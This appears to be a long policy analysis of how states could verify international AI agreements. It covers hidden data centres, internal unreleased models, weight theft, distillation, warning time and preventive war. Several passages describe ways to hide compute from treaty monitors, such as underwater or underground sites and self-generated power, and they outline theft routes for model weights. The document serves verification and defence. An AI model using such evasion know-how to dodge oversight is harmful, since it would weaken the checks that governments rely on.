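| A finished model kept for internal use | Leaks, company reports, staff | How capable it is |

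### A data centre nobody knows about

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of ways to check AI treaties, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 MW. Anyone watching the public grid could notice a new load of that size. A state careful to hide the cluster would generate the power itself, which is feasible because the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

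Nearly all of that power becomes heat. A mine could hide the cooling equipment, but the heat would still have to come out somewhere. Seawater would carry away the heat from an underwater site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that such a site could support training on 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Heat sensors would probably miss it unless the water was very shallow or calm. Underwater microphones might find it, depending on what inspection rights a treaty gave. An underground site is easier to maintain, and its builders could pass the work off as mining, but once finished it may be easier to find than an underwater one.

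Chips are harder to hide than buildings because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. That limits the size of a hidden cluster only very loosely, since Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. But the missing chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, and according to the study, a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult but not impossible to hide.

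Data centres need specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records can help reveal hidden sites, as can infrared images and social media posts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends all of these but predicts they will have difficulty detecting a site that is underwater or has strong security.

### The odds of staying hidden

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imagines that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that both governments are competent. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post explaining the proposal, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5%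 of existing chips. A million missing chips out of 20.2 million is a larger share, about 5%, but that count does not assume a deal under which both sides search together.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research, and the hidden project has about 500,000. AI Futures Project gives the hidden project less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and moving fast enough to win. The chance is low largely because the project would be slow. Under the formula for software progress described earlier, a project with 0.5% of the research compute would improve its methods at about 9% of the speed, even with as many researchers as everyone else combined.

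The weak point in this argument is that the deal also slows everyone else. If it cut legal research to 5% of its former speed, a hidden project moving at 9% would be faster. The plan would also make AI research public, so a hidden project could use everyone else's methods. For that reason, the plan would have progress come mainly from adding chips, which a hidden project cannot download. A reader of the group's blog raised a different objection, that China might sign and cheat simply because the deal would slow the United States, and would then gain even if its secret project failed. In *Plan A*, a note on further research, Larsen (2026) says that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

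Anthropic's disclosure in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations makes it look easier to hide a project. A LessWrong comment, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on watching large clusters. Running at a third of full speed, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about six months and draw some 13 MW. By one 2023 estimate, the world already had about 500 data centres above 10 MW, so such a site could pass for an ordinary one.

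There are two reasons not to draw a stronger conclusion. Another commenter noted that the disclosure covered most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Also, a final training run takes less compute than the rest of AI development. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could repeat a known recipe but could run few of the experiments needed to find new ones.

The remaining way to detect a hidden project is through its staff. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Well-known AI researchers who stopped publishing might attract similar notice. But the Soviet biological weapons programme is a less encouraging precedent. If it employed 20,000 people on average from 1973 to 1989, it accumulated 320,000 person-years of secret work before its first senior defector. At that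 rate, a project with 2,000 staff would have about a 2% chance of a senior defection in three years. This is close to a worst case for detection, since the estimate rests on a single programme that is remembered partly because it stayed secret so long, in a country whose citizens could not freely leave.

A hidden site with hundreds of thousands of chips would probably come to light, though perhaps only after years. The AI Futures Project takes until 2040 to become very confident that none exists, with the help of inventions such as reliable lie detectors. A site with 10,000 chips might never be found.

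### Secret work at a known site

A data centre has the same fans and substation whatever its chips are doing, so observers can't tell from them how a company uses its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sample disclosures from an imaginary AI company. Research on new capabilities takes 66% of the company's compute in the first and 20% in the second, where serving customers takes 51%.

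Power use offers a small clue to a hidden training run. In a large run, tens of thousands of chips work in step and pause together. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that this could make a site's power draw jump by tens of megawatts at once. Answering unrelated questions from thousands of customers would produce a steadier load. But the swings strain the grid, so operators already have a reason to smooth them out, and anyone hiding a training run would have another.

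Better evidence comes from inside the data center. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log what every chip does and for whom. They consider the logs alone too easy to falsify, but estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's chips, a company with a million H100s could still conceal work on 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

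Outsiders who are given access may still be restricted in what they can report. When Anthropic gave METR confidential data for the assessment described earlier, it kept the right to remove non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government should expect less openness than METR received as an American organisation invited in by an American company.

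### Models that stay inside the company

An internal model is one that its developer has trained and may be using but has not released. Outsiders usually learn of one by accident or because the developer chooses to tell them. In March 2026, a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a powerful new model called Mythos (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic released a preview version in April, so the leak gave outsiders only a few weeks' notice.

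In August Anthropic volunteered more in a risk report, describing an unreleased "Model 2" that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for programming and for generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it did not intend to release. Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

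The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 replaced such hints with measurements. Anthropic's charts show the pretraining loss of three internal models and their scores on the company's own version of a combined capability index. The table uses figures from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Newest leading release | Its loss | Its score | Internal model's loss | Internal model's score | Gap in score |
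|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Anthropic's best released score rose by 9.5 points between June and November, or about 1.9 points a month. At that pace, November's 6.9-point gap equals three to four months of progress. The gap in score grew while the gap in loss barely moved, which is another sign that loss does not measure much of what later training adds.

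The only evidence available for OpenAI is its models' losses. In November, its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732, 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, compared with an earlier rate of 0.022 a year. At the recent rate, the difference of 0.029 between the two models is about two months of progress, compared with sixteen at the earlier rate.

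So the two companies were holding models roughly two to four months ahead of what the public could use. Neither disclosure covers a Chinese developer. CAISI put the best Chinese model about eight months behind, but it compared only released models. If American developers' unreleased models are two to four months ahead of their released ones, and Chinese developers' are zero to four months ahead, the gap between the best models, released or not, is somewhere between six and twelve months. The United States is clearly ahead, but the size of its lead is much less certain than a comparison of released models suggests.

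A delay of a few months can still matter if rivals are trying to restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a speed of zero to a maximum of one. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, somewhere between the two. If both firms keep pace with safety, neither risks a disaster. Now suppose that each firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, until it deploys the result. A firm that breaks ranks and races at full speed gains a lead of

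(1 − g) × L

before its rival can see it. With g at one half and L at four months, the lead is worth two months of full-speed work. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat, and the harder restraint becomes to sustain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden capability earns nothing until the firm deploys it. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 to write code, so the temptation to hide capabilities is probably stronger in practice. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

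### Stolen weights

Copying raises a different problem, because model weights are a file that can be moved quickly. The weights of DeepSeek's V3 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. A thief could copy in an afternoon what the owner needed months and a large data centre to produce. The owner would still have the original, so nothing would appear to be missing.

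*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, is the standard study of how AI model weights could be stolen. It identified 38 ways an attacker could get at weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware before delivery. It also defined five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The RAND team judged that no company could yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

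One defence is to slow the theft. If a company limits the data leaving its servers to one megabit a second, stealing 700 gigabytes would take 65 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025, but they don't stop an employee from carrying out a drive.

Known cases are few, but they suggest that victims find out late. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted by an American jury in January 2026, began copying files about Google's AI chips and software in May 2022, and Google did not discover it until late 2023. The files contained trade secrets rather than model weights, but a government that steals weights would presumably be at least as careful as Ding was. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which learned of an attack on a leading American company's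 AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events. The games show that people in these positions quickly conclude that theft is worth trying, but not how often real thefts succeed.

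### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer that cannot steal a rival's stronger model can instead distil it by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Companies that sell AI services cannot avoid exposing those answers, because customers are paying for them.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In a later paper on the race to 2028, Anthropic wrote that distillation attacks and evasion of export controls had let Chinese AI stay close behind. It argued that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both.

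If each alleged exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to build a leading model from alone, but it could matter much more in the later stages of training, where a few good worked examples can have a large effect. The figure of 12 to 24 months is harder to assess because it combines distillation with smuggled chips, and because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter export controls. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, although some of the web pages in its training data contained them.

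Distillation is easier to notice than theft because the copier has to send its questions to the victim's own servers, but the victim cannot see how much the copier learned. That uncertainty affects estimates of how fast a developer is improving more than estimates of how capable its models are now. CAISI could measure DeepSeek V4's ability directly, however DeepSeek achieved it. But if a model got some of its ability from Claude, its performance is weak evidence of how fast its maker would advance if Anthropic cut off access. American officials could easily overrate Chinese research, or attribute to copying progress that Chinese engineers made themselves.

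### Models anyone can download

Publishing a model's weights gives every country the same capability on the same day. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security lists such pathways of diffusion among the features of AI that matter most, because they determine how fast an advantage erodes. Open release also makes it clear who has the model, whereas theft spreads the capability but hides who has it.

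Publishing an open model shows only the minimum that its users can do, because anyone can train it further in private. Publication may also reveal how the model was trained. After DeepSeek released R1 with an account of its training, other developers could reproduce much of the approach.

The AI Futures Project proposes diffusion as a deliberate policy. Governments would publish all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no single state or company would have a secret worth stealing. But everyone would also gain whatever dangerous abilities the research makes possible, so the plan depends on strict control of chips.

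### Running a copy on fewer chips

A copied model does nothing until someone runs it. The number of copies a state can run at once is

copies = chips available for running models / chips needed per copy.

Suppose a model needs 50 chips per copy. A leader with 500,000 spare chips can run 10,000 copies, while a thief with a tenth as many chips can run 1,000 copies of the same model. China has about 9% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's middle estimate, so if it obtained the best model, it could run about a tenth as many copies as the rest of the world combined.

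How much the leader's extra chips matter depends on the task. If a model writes a correct program on 5% of its attempts, as in the earlier example, a leader that runs a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed, while a thief with enough chips for only ten has a 40% chance. For a task that the model nearly always completes the first time, such as finding a known kind of software flaw, one copy may be enough and the extra chips add little. A small state with a stolen model could therefore be dangerous in a cyberattack even if it remained a negligible economic competitor.

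This limit matters most in AI research. By the formula given earlier, a developer with the same number of human researchers as its competitor and a tenth of the research compute improves its methods at about 35% of the competitor's speed. Once copies of a model do most of the research, the labour also depends on chips, so labour, compute and speed all fall to a tenth of the competitor's. A thief without the chips to run a stolen model therefore gains less from it as AI automates more research.

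Stolen models also become outdated quickly. Anyone who stole Anthropic's internal model in August 2026 would have had a model that scored 175.8, slightly better than any Claude model then on sale. By November, Fable 5.2 had passed it and Anthropic's own best model was 10.5 points ahead, so the thief would have had to steal a newer model to keep up.

### Does copying help the balance?

Copying narrows the gap between rivals and makes the size of the gap harder to judge. Suppose the leader has ten times its rival's hardware and a six-month lead in methods, which multiplies its effective compute by 2.4 according to the earlier estimate. Its effective compute is then 24 times the rival's. If the rival steals the methods, the ratio falls to 10. A leader that does not know whether the theft happened has to allow for any ratio from 10 to 24.

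That range is wide, but copying can bring a rival only up to the leader's level. A worried leader can therefore estimate the worst that theft could do by assuming that the rival already has the leader's best model and counting the rival's chips. A breakthrough that the rival makes by itself has no such limit. Third countries are worse placed to make this estimate because they do not know how good the leader's internal model is.

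In a crisis, keeping a copied model secret does more harm than the copying itself. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. The leader, unaware of the theft, puts its chance of winning at 75%, while the thief knows it is really 50%. No deal is acceptable to both, because this 25-point difference in beliefs outweighs the combined cost of war, which is 20. If both knew about the theft, they would both prefer any split giving the leader between 40 and 60 to war. A secret copy works like the secret alliance described earlier, but a thief has an extra reason to keep quiet, because the victim would fix the security flaw if it found out. An open release narrows the capability gap just as much without creating the difference in beliefs.

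Diffusion therefore favours balance most when it is public and the rivals' hardware is not too unequal. Even then, a narrow gap can still lead to conflict. In games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time, so several powers remained. But the races also tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

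## Warning time when capability rises quickly

A government that discovers a rival's advance still needs time to do something about it. It can keep the balance only if

D + R < T,

where D is the delay before it detects the advance, R is the time it needs to respond, and T is the time the rival needs to turn the advance into a decisive lead, one that other states can no longer offset. Warning time is what remains after detection, T − D, so it has to be longer than the response.

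The test for verifying warhead limits, r × (D + R) < S, is the same condition with T equal to S / r. Cold War analysts could estimate both r, how fast a rival was adding warheads, and S, how many added warheads would matter. With AI, researchers disagree about how fast capability is rising, and nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive.

### Nuclear breakout

Governments have negotiated over a quantity like T before, in the case of Iran. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Centrifuges produce it by concentrating uranium's fissile isotope, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

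breakout time = separative work needed for one bomb / separative work done per year.

Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, each of which does about 0.9 units a year, so together they would need about 13 months. Iran could also keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, which would have cut the time to about 11 months, close to the one year that American negotiators wanted. They had put this breakout time at two to three months before the deal.

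The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, bases its goals for detecting a diversion of nuclear material on how quickly a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
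| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

In every row the detection goal is at least as long as the longest conversion time. A state that diverted metal just after an inspection could have its parts ready before the next one, so these goals by themselves leave no time for a response.

The Iran deal changed all three terms of the condition. The cap on centrifuges raised T to about a year. Inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant daily, and instruments monitored enrichment there continuously, which cut D. At a suspicious undeclared site, Iran could delay inspectors for at most 24 days. The deal also shortened R by settling part of the response in advance. Any one of the other parties could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted otherwise. In the worst of these cases, D + R is 54 days, although sanctions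 take much longer to hurt.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. In July 2024 the US secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. At that point, even daily inspections would have left too little time for anything except a military response.

### A six-month response to an AI advance

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose an agreement requires AI developers to report every quarter. An advance made just after one report closes goes unreported for three months. If analysts then need a month and governments take two more to decide, the response starts six months after the advance. At that rate, the best score has risen about 7 points by then. In Epoch AI's data,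 that is also the gap between OpenAI's first preview of a reasoning model, in September 2024, and the full version released that December.

A single release can use up much of that margin. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, 5 points above the old one, or about four months of progress at the trend rate. A government on the six-month cycle would respond in May 2027, when the record would be about 181. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 by 17 November. But both companies are American, so their rivalry does not show how quickly a foreign state could catch up.

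The table shows how far the best score would rise during response cycles of different lengths.

| Response cycle | Total delay | At 14 points a year | At 28 | At 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report, 1 month of analysis, 2 months to decide | 6 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Monthly report, 1 month of analysis, 2 months to decide | 4 months | 4.7 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| Monthly report, 2 weeks of analysis, 2 weeks to decide | 2 months | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 |

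The best-supported estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months, or 7 to 9 points at the current trend. That lead has not been decisive, so a six-month cycle may be tolerable for now. If the pace doubled, the frontier would gain 14 points during the same cycle, as much as it now gains in a year.

The cycle is even longer if reports cover only released models. Anthropic's best internal model in November was three to four months ahead of its best released one. Adding that delay brings the total to nine or ten months, equivalent to 10.5 to 12 points.

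A quarterly report might also miss a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154 and a plausible range of about 151.5 to 158.4. That range is about 7 points wide, while the trend adds 3.5 points a quarter. If the pace doubled for one quarter, the increase could be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Some of that error probably affects all models alike, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than the ranges suggest.

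### What the loss data revealed in November

For most of 2026, outsiders did not know that OpenAI's pretraining had sped up, although they had seen the resulting models. Cotra and Denain found that the pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than in previous years. OpenAI published the figures on 22 November, nine months after the change.

At the recent rate, OpenAI would need about two and a half to four months to get from its unreleased model's loss of 0.732 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities. At the old rate, it would need 17 to 28 months. A government that takes six months to respond would have too little time at the recent rate but ample time at the old one.

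METR gives several reasons not to extrapolate the recent rate with much confidence. The figures cover only 13 models, all tested on text from OpenAI's codebase. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the acceleration could be from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how analysts fit the trend. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break.

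In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation for why the measures disagree. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning, and getting better at this can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill in some years and from pretraining in others. METR says it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

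A more reassuring explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used spare computing power, all at about the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has a different worry, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

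The catch-up explanation fits OpenAI well, but it may not be complete. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and it had not stalled beforehand. Even if OpenAI's acceleration was a one-off, it shows how warning time could be short. A rival that seems to have stalled may be accumulating research that it can apply all at once, and outsiders who judge by its past rate of progress will then expect far more time than they have.

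### When AI does the research

AI could shorten warning further by speeding up its own development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Better AI would then supply more research labour, which would produce still better AI, even without new chips.

Whether this loop accelerates depends on a quantity that Davidson calls r:

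r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

If r is 1.5, doubling the research input eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and the amount of research rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and gives the total time elapsed after each.

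| Doublings of efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 12 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 29.6 | 15 | 10 |

A developer with an r of 1.5 and one with an r of 0.7 look the same after three months and are still hard to tell apart after five or six. By month ten, the first is 32 times as efficient as when it started, while the second is less than six times as efficient. A government that waited until the difference was obvious and then took six months to respond would be too late if r were 1.5.

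Davidson warns that the usual estimates of r are too high, because developers were enlarging their training runs while they measured the gains from their methods, and those methods work best at large scale. In a hypothetical example, a company's methods seem to improve about threefold in a year, but only 2.5-fold with training compute held constant. Davidson guesses that the correction is small and wants companies to publish the data needed to check.

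Researchers disagree about how far the loop has already started. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that more research labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress without causing a shortage of compute for experiments. That is evidence against the prediction by some economists that a shortage would slow progress early, but Davidson thinks one could still come later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

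Capability scores have accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to those models. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. If the two companies benefited from the same large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, Anthropic's recent speedup is weaker evidence that AI is now improving itself. The same pattern would also mean a company can fall behind for a year and then double its pace.

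Growth rates are at least easier to measure than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. The doubling time of that length changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one kind of systematic error could raise or lower the lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, an untested bias that could affect the growth rate.

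Outsiders would have more warning if progress depended mainly on hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) observes that task length and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and concludes that the two must grow in proportion. If so, satellites could give early notice of a change in capability by detecting changes in data center construction. But the jump in OpenAI's pretraining suggests that this relationship can fail over months, the period that matters for a response.

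### Preventive war under uncertainty

States that expect to run out of time may attack while they can. In the earlier example, both sides foresaw that A would become stronger, which gave B a reason to fight. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro asked what happens when the shift in power results from a choice, such as building a nuclear weapon, that the other side may not see.

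As in that example, the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, but A's chance of winning now rises from 40% to 70% only if A builds a new weapon. In peace, B holds 60 of the prize and A holds 40. If A builds the weapon and B does nothing, B can be sure of only 20, whereas attacking at once is worth 50 to B.

If B can see everything A does, B will attack as soon as A starts building. A would then get 30 from war instead of 40 from peace, so A does not build and there is no war. If A's work is hidden, A may build anyway. Compared with peace, A gains 40 if B notices too late or not at all, and loses 10 if B attacks in time, so A is better off building unless B's chance of noticing in time is at least 80%.

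B, for its part, has to decide on partial evidence. If q is B's estimate of the chance that A is building, attacking is worthwhile when

q × (loss if A builds and B waits) > cost of attacking now.

The loss is 40 and the cost is 10, so B should attack once it thinks the chance is above 25%. B would therefore be willing to start a war that is probably a mistake. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was justified largely by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. They also conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against a country that is not building weapons.

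Iran in 2025 fits parts of the argument. In March, US intelligence judged that Iran was not building a bomb, but Iran's breakout time was very short. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Both were attacking a much weaker state that had no nuclear weapons.

The argument about hidden building applies quite well to AI. A company can keep a model internal for months, and the same data centre can serve customers or train a stronger model. A also cannot easily prove that it is not seeking a decisive lead, since nearly everything it would do to seek one is also ordinary business. Debs and Monteiro's solution, in which B's threat deters a clearly visible decision to build, is therefore weaker for AI, because B may be able to observe only a long series of commercial decisions.

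The assumption that B loses only 10 by attacking does not hold for the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. If B lost 50 instead, and A's advance would take all 60 that B holds, B would have to be at least 83% sure of that advance before attacking. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop apparently harmless work. They also think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not destroy the programme.

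They make an exception for a rival whose AI is evidently improving itself very quickly. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war, and a government might accept that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. In the bargaining model, better evidence of such rapid improvement would raise q and make an attack more likely, unless the evidence came early enough for the two sides to agree on a limit. A full-scale preventive war over AI currently looks unlikely, but states have less drastic options, including sabotage.

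### Does deployment give more time?

The strongest reason to expect longer warning is that a state must put a capable model to use in factories, laboratories and armed forces before the model makes it powerful, which usually takes years and is hard to hide. Similarly, Iran's breakout time covered only the material for a bomb, and turning that material into a weapon that a missile could carry would have taken longer. For AI, T would include the time to build a capability and the time to deploy it.

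In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and machine tools, change the balance of power when a country spreads them through its whole economy, which takes decades. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. A large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers mattered more than a few brilliant inventors. A rival can observe this kind of change in trade statistics, university enrolments and factory output.

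Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar argument about the present in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from the power its users give it.

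Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A 5-point gain on the index can therefore overstate how much the balance has changed. The most alarming military uses would also require physical systems. To threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent, a state would have to build and test sensors that find submarines or interceptors that stop missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even systems designed by superintelligence.

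The argument is much weaker for uses that need no outside customers or new factories. An AI company can adopt its own model as soon as it works, as Anthropic's staff did with the unreleased Model 2. If Davidson's estimate that research labour has doubled the speed of progress is correct, deployment inside a few companies has had a large effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures such deployment by counting its researchers' use of coding agents, their experiments and the lines of code they change, though it also describes the agents' performance as uneven. Outsiders know about this use because the companies chose to disclose it.

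| Use of AI | What deployment requires | Likely time | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Changes across many industries | Years to decades | High |
| New weapons and defences | Factories, testing and training | Years | Moderate to high |
| Cyberattacks | Chips and access to targets | Days to months | Low until the attack |
| AI research | Chips and internal software | Weeks to months | Low |

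The times in the table are rough judgments, but they differ widely between rows. A six-month response is probably fast enough for the first two uses and too slow for the others. Those faster uses do not give a state a decisive lead on their own, since it still has to turn a better model into wealth or weapons. But if automated research put one state several years ahead in capability before its rivals noticed, they would start responding when it was already deploying that capability, and would have to catch up in research and deployment at the same time.

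## Whether rivals gain from revealing their strength

A government can sometimes learn a rival's strength because the rival chooses to show it. States have paraded weapons and tested them in public, but they have also hidden whole armies. Whether a state reveals its strength depends on what it would gain if other states believed the display and what it would lose once they knew its capabilities.

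### When a secret is worth keeping

Some weapons, such as tanks, work just as well after a rival learns about them, but others fail once a rival understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls the second kind clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret. When a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union found countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their tracking ability.

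A state cannot deter a rival with a capability the rival does not know about, and a claim without evidence is hard to believe. Green and Long suggest that before revealing a capability, a government ask whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how easily the rival could counter this one. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command. It would have been valuable in a war, but Soviet engineers could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to hide it.

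In 1983, Washington published radio intercepts to show that Moscow was lying about how its forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications. Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that, in a long peacetime rivalry, states are more likely to reveal a capability when they can duplicate it and doubt that the rival can counter it.

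The bargaining model gives a rough idea of how much a state can afford to lose by disclosure. Suppose a prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%. B, unaware of it, will concede at most 60. A expects 65 from war, so it would rather fight. If A reveals the weapon and B cannot counter it, both put A's chance at 75%, and an even division of the gains from peace gives A 75. If B counters it completely, A gets only 50. A does better to reveal the weapon as long as its chance stays above 65%. In general, disclosure pays when

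d × V < c_A,

where d is the drop in A's chance of winning that disclosure causes, V is the value of the prize and c_A is A's cost of war.

The rule assumes that A would otherwise fight, so it applies better in a crisis than in peacetime. It also suggests that states should be willing to reveal more when a war would be more destructive. Nuclear powers in a crisis should therefore be fairly open about most of what they have, although they may still hide a weapon that is useful only as a surprise.

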